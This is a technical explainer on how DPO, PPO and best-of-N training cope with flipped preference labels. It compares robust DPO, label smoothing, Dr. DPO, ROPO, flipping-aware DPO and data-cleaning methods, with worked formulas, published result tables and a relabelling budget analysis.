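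Let A be a pair's loss under the correct label and B its loss under the reversed one. With robust DPO, the 75% of labels that are correct each contribute 1.5A − 0.5B, and the 25% that are reversed contribute 1.5B − 0.5A. The average is

0.75 × (1.5A − 0.5B) + 0.25 × (1.5B − 0.5A) = A

so robust DPO recovers the clean loss on average. The same cancellation works for any ε below one half, because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. With label smoothing the average is 0.625A + 0.375B, which is what plain DPO would have if 37.5% of the labels were wrong.

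Label smoothing therefore lowers the margin that DPO fits, while robust DPO raises it. L(l,w) equals L(w,l) plus the margin m, so label smoothing adds εm to the DPO loss and robust DPO subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε). If labellers prefer one response 90% of the time before any flips, the corresponding margin is 2.20. After 25% of the labels flip, plain DPO fits a margin of 0.85, label smoothing 0.41 and robust DPO 2.20.

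The correction in robust DPO increases variance. At a flip rate of 25%, the standard deviation of a pair's loss due to random flips is 0.43 times the size of its margin under plain DPO and 0.87 times under robust DPO. At 40%, it is 0.49 times and 2.45 times. Robust DPO also encourages memorisation more, because its loss on a pair with one label falls without limit as the margin grows, even if the label is wrong. With label smoothing set for a 25% flip rate, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or 1.10, so smoothing can limit memorisation even though it worsens the shrinkage.

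In full, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for linear policies with d features and M labels is proportional to

√(d/M) / (s × β × (1 − 2ε))

where s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins the policy can produce. If the reference model covers the features well, the shortfall in true reward has a bound of the same form. For neural networks, the bound includes a term that more labels don't remove.

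They tested both corrections on film reviews with GPT-2 Large, using a sentiment classifier as the gold reward and flipping 40% of the labels. The table gives the average gold reward:

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

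The test was favourable because the researchers flipped labels at a known rate and kept only pairs whose sentiment scores clearly differed. Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped PPO, perhaps because smoothing stopped the reward model from memorising wrong labels.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, point out that robust DPO has the same optimum as clean training only if the assumed flip rate is exactly right. Label smoothing meets that standard only at ε = 0.5, where it ignores the labels altogether. But an assumed rate that is too low still undoes part of the shrinkage. If the true flip rate is 10% and the true gap is 2.20, robust DPO fits these gaps with unlimited data:

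| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.78 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 15% | 3.11 |
| 20% | No limit |

Overestimating the error rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. In this example, 18% of the labels favour the less popular response. If the assumed rate is higher than that, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This may be why Chowdhury and colleagues got their best test accuracy on HH-RLHF with an assumed rate of 10%, the lowest they tried, although some estimates put the dataset's error rate above 25%.

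Knowing the average flip rate isn't enough if the rate varies between prompts. Suppose labellers flip 5% of labels on trivia questions and 35% on legal ones, and an engineer assumes 20% for both. For pairs with a true gap of 2.20, robust DPO then fits an unlimited gap on trivia questions and a gap of 0.85 on legal ones.

Plain DPO may be less sensitive to this variation if training stops early. Im and Li expect their guarantee for short training to hold with the average flip rate, because their proof depends on how many labels are wrong. But the guarantee covers only how well the model ranks new pairs.

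### Giving less weight to labels that contradict the policy

Some methods avoid estimating a flip rate by changing how hard each label pushes. Under plain DPO, if the policy puts the better response 3 points ahead, a reversed label pushes 20 times as hard as a correct one. Other losses reduce that ratio:

| Loss | Push of a reversed label relative to a correct one |
|---|---|
| DPO | 20 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.25 | 2.7 |
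| ROPO, usual setting | 2.3 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 1 | 1 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 0.5 | 0.05 |

Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces the average DPO loss with

−τ × log(average of σ(m)^(1/τ))

Wu and colleagues' method multiplies each pair's usual weight by a factor proportional to σ(m)^(1/τ), so a label counts for less when the policy contradicts it, and τ controls how strongly. The factor is largest for the pairs with the lowest loss, which is the reverse of ordinary worst-case training, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case. Correct labels therefore also lose influence when the policy is wrong. The method depends on the policy learning the majority pattern before it fits the label errors.

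Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with DPO and Dr. DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. On the original labels, DPO won 54.4% of comparisons and Dr. DPO won 56.7%. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 49.0% and Dr. DPO won 61.7%. Dr. DPO also had a lower KL divergence at 40% noise, 7.96 against 8.32 for DPO, and they report that it was no higher than DPO's on the original labels.

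Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when the labels got worse, while its accuracy on test pairs fell from 66% to 59%. Differences of a few points in these win rates may therefore mean little.

ROPO combines a less aggressive loss with filtering. Liang and colleagues add the term σ(−m) to the DPO loss and, in most experiments, give it 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. This term can't exceed 1, so a badly fitted pair has limited influence. On its own, its optimum is to always choose the majority's response, at any flip rate below one half. This discards the strength of the preference, since a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split get the same target. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for this reason.

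ROPO then drops the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. For each dropped pair, it samples new responses from the policy, pairs them with the two original responses, and labels the original response in each pair as better. It keeps the new pair with the lowest loss and resumes training.

Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss is poor at separating wrong labels from correct ones. For a given policy, however, both terms of their ROPO loss also fall as the margin rises, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as the DPO loss. Any advantage must therefore come from the policy trained with the ROPO loss. That advantage was substantial on Reddit summaries, where wrong labels made up 60% of the 20% of pairs with the largest losses under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO.

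The researchers also added ROPO's components one at a time. These are win rates against an older OpenAI model for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback:

| Training | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

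ROPO's new loss accounts for more of the gain than filtering does at both noise levels, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. On the original labels, the loss and the filter together did slightly worse than DPO, and ROPO beat DPO only with the new responses added. That small gain may come more from fresher data than from tolerance of noise.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

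Flipping-aware DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives each pair its own flip rate ε. Its loss compares the recorded label with the probability of seeing that label after a possible flip:

loss = −log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m))

If 90% of unflipped labels favour one response and 25% of labels flip, 70% of recorded labels favour it. The loss is still lowest when σ(m) is 0.9, the true preference rate, and it doesn't need robust DPO's negative weight. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on training, and above 50% the loss trains the policy towards the opposite of the recorded label.

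The flip rate ε is hard to estimate because we can't distinguish flips from real disagreement using the labels alone. To estimate it, Xu and colleagues assume that it follows a logistic regression on a few features, such as response length. They alternate between training this regression and training the policy. They prove that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the regression converges if the policy is accurate, but they don't prove that both can be learned together from scratch.

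Good initial estimates improve accuracy. At a 20% flip rate on HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with large quality differences, accuracy was 77–85% when both models trained together from the start and 97–99% when the flip-rate model had a warm-up period first.

To test flipping-aware DPO, Xu and colleagues scored each pair's text features with a randomly initialised model and flipped the labels of pairs that scored above a threshold. With 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean test pairs was 55% with DPO or ROPO, 57% with label smoothing or robust DPO, and 71% with flipping-aware DPO. On HH Golden, the other corrections didn't improve accuracy much either, but they raised the win rate from DPO's 21% to between 38% and 58%, while flipping-aware DPO raised it to 88%.

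This noise suited the method well. The regression used only length, yet its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. It would do worse against a common bias, the preference for long answers. That bias causes a wrong label only when the worse response is longer, and the regression's features are averages and absolute differences, which don't show which response is longer.

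### Leaving out doubtful labels

Filtering can also happen while a reward model trains. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches points from two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the labelled responses and the other contains the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between two points is the distance between their texts' embeddings plus the difference between the label and the predicted score. The method matches only a fixed share of the points, so the labels with the largest mismatches stay out of training.

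Suppose nine almost identical refusals are labelled "safe" and a tenth is labelled "unsafe". The reward model predicts "safe" for all ten, so the "unsafe" label is a poor match for any of the predictions. With a quota of 90%, the method leaves that label out. If labellers had wrongly marked all ten as unsafe, the labels would agree with each other and the method would keep them.

In tests with injected noise, the method lowered squared error on clean labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out, since the errors without the embeddings were 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. The best quota was roughly one minus the noise rate, so an engineer still has to guess how many labels are wrong. The method also scores single responses, whereas most preference datasets contain pairs.

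Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training. They used four public datasets and added no noise, which makes theirs the most relevant test of errors that occur naturally. Some methods asked GPT-4o to check each label, and others used a vote among six public reward models. Either could remove the doubtful pairs or flip their labels. One method ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. A separate reward model then scored the responses of Llama-3-8B after DPO:

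| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote worked best on every dataset, while flipping their labels helped only on HH-RLHF. Flipping gains so little because it also makes the correct flagged labels wrong. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 40% wrong, and at that error rate a label on a close pair carries only 4% of the information in a clean one. If fewer than half are wrong, flipping makes the data worse.

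Yeh and Li also examined 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions without product details. Changing the labels could not fix these pairs. Keeping complex prompts improved the score on three datasets even when no one checked the labels, although the gain on HelpSteer2 was negligible. The benefits of cleaning therefore don't show how many labels were wrong.

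Majority-vote removal also raised the average reward on all four datasets with six of the eight training losses that Yeh and Li tried. Across five language models, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but helped in only half the cases on the other two datasets. Some of the gain may reflect biases that the voting reward models share with the reward model that scored the results. GPT-4o also preferred the models trained on cleaned data, but the reported rates count ties in their favour, so a rate above 50% doesn't prove an improvement.

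### Gains on the original labels

For changes to the loss, the original labels are a much harder test than injected flips. This table gives the change in win rate compared with plain DPO, in percentage points:

| Correction | Tested by | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Wu and colleagues | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| Robust DPO | Wu and colleagues | −2.2 | +4.5 |
| Dr. DPO | Wu and colleagues | +2.3 | +12.7 |
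| ROPO | Liang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | +0.5 | +5.0 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +5.5 |

The tests used different models and data, so we can't rank the methods from them. They show that success against injected flips is weak evidence of an improvement on the original labels. One reason may be that many natural errors occur when two responses are close in quality, a pattern the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for. A correction for random flips would then treat ordinary uncertainty as error and make the reward gaps between responses too wide.

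ROPO did much better on Reddit summaries, where it raised Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's summaries from 63% to 79% on the original labels. ROPO's extra pairs train the policy to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, so part of the gain could come from better imitation of those summaries.

The results for robust DPO conflict. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF improved its win rate over the reference model by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with label smoothing. In Yeh and Li's experiments, robust DPO scored 0.5 to 1.8 reward points below plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Cleaning the data raised robust DPO's scores, but plain DPO on the cleaned data still did better. The conflict may come from tuning, because robust DPO takes larger steps than plain DPO at the same learning rate and also needs a flip rate.

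### Corrections for PPO and best-of-N

Cleaning the data can help all three methods, since they all learn from the same pairs. Most of the corrected losses also work for a reward model, because they depend only on the margin, and the difference in reward-model scores can replace the difference in implicit reward. The film-review experiment is the main evidence that training the reward model with a corrected loss helps PPO. Xu and colleagues also write their loss for a reward model, but they trained only policies in their experiments.

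A better reward model doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Pan and colleagues used their improved reward model to train two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO. On three safety benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than with ordinary reward-model training. Robust losses also widen the gaps between reward scores, so a PPO run at the same β will move further from the reference model. An engineer who has lowered β to compensate for flips should raise it again.

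A correction helps best-of-N only if it changes which response ranks first. In the earlier example with four responses, flipped labels led best-of-N to pick the response worth 3 over the one worth 4. A robust loss with the right ε would correct that choice. None of these studies tested their corrections with best-of-N.

Reward-model distillation gives DPO-style training some of the reward model's advantages. It first fits a reward model to all the labels, then trains the policy until its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's score gaps. The target gap for each pair is finite and depends on many labels, so a single wrong label can't push the policy's gap up without limit. Im and Li mention a pessimistic version, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024 to learn rewards more robustly. Distillation still passes any shrinkage or bias in the reward model on to the policy.

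### Relabelling old pairs or buying new ones

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 pairs with one label each, 25% of the labels are randomly flipped (ε = 0.25), and the budget allows 10,000 more labels of the same quality. On close pairs, each label carries (1 − 2ε)² = 0.25 times as much information as a clean one, so the 10,000 existing labels are equivalent to 2,500 clean ones.

If each pair has a right answer and errors are independent, a second label on each of the 10,000 old pairs would agree with the first 62.5% of the time. Keeping only those 6,250 pairs lowers the error rate from 25% to 10%, which makes the data worth 6,250 × 0.64 = 4,000 clean labels. Labelling 10,000 new pairs instead makes the full set worth 20,000 × 0.25 = 5,000 clean labels, so it is the better use of 10,000 extra labels.

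Relabelling makes more sense for pairs that already look doubtful. Imagine a filter that flags 2,000 of the old pairs, of which 60% have the wrong label. The other 8,000 then have an error rate of about 16%. The options compare as follows:

| Use of the 10,000 labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| Label every old pair again and keep those that agree | 4,000 |
| Label 10,000 new pairs | 5,000 |
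| Drop the flagged pairs and label 10,000 new ones | About 6,100 |
| Relabel the flagged pairs and label 8,000 new ones | About 6,100 |

The last two options tie because a flagged label is almost useless, so replacing it helps as much as labelling a new pair. Relabelling the flagged pairs is cheaper if new prompts are expensive to collect. Dropping the pairs is better if their prompts are poor, as many were in HelpSteer2.

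It can be worth paying more for more accurate labellers. A label with a 5% error rate is worth 0.81 clean labels, and 3.2 times as much as a label with a 25% error rate.

A small number of repeated labels is still useful for estimating the flip rate ε. With 1,000 pairs labelled twice, the agreement formula gives ε to within about 3 percentage points if labellers err independently.
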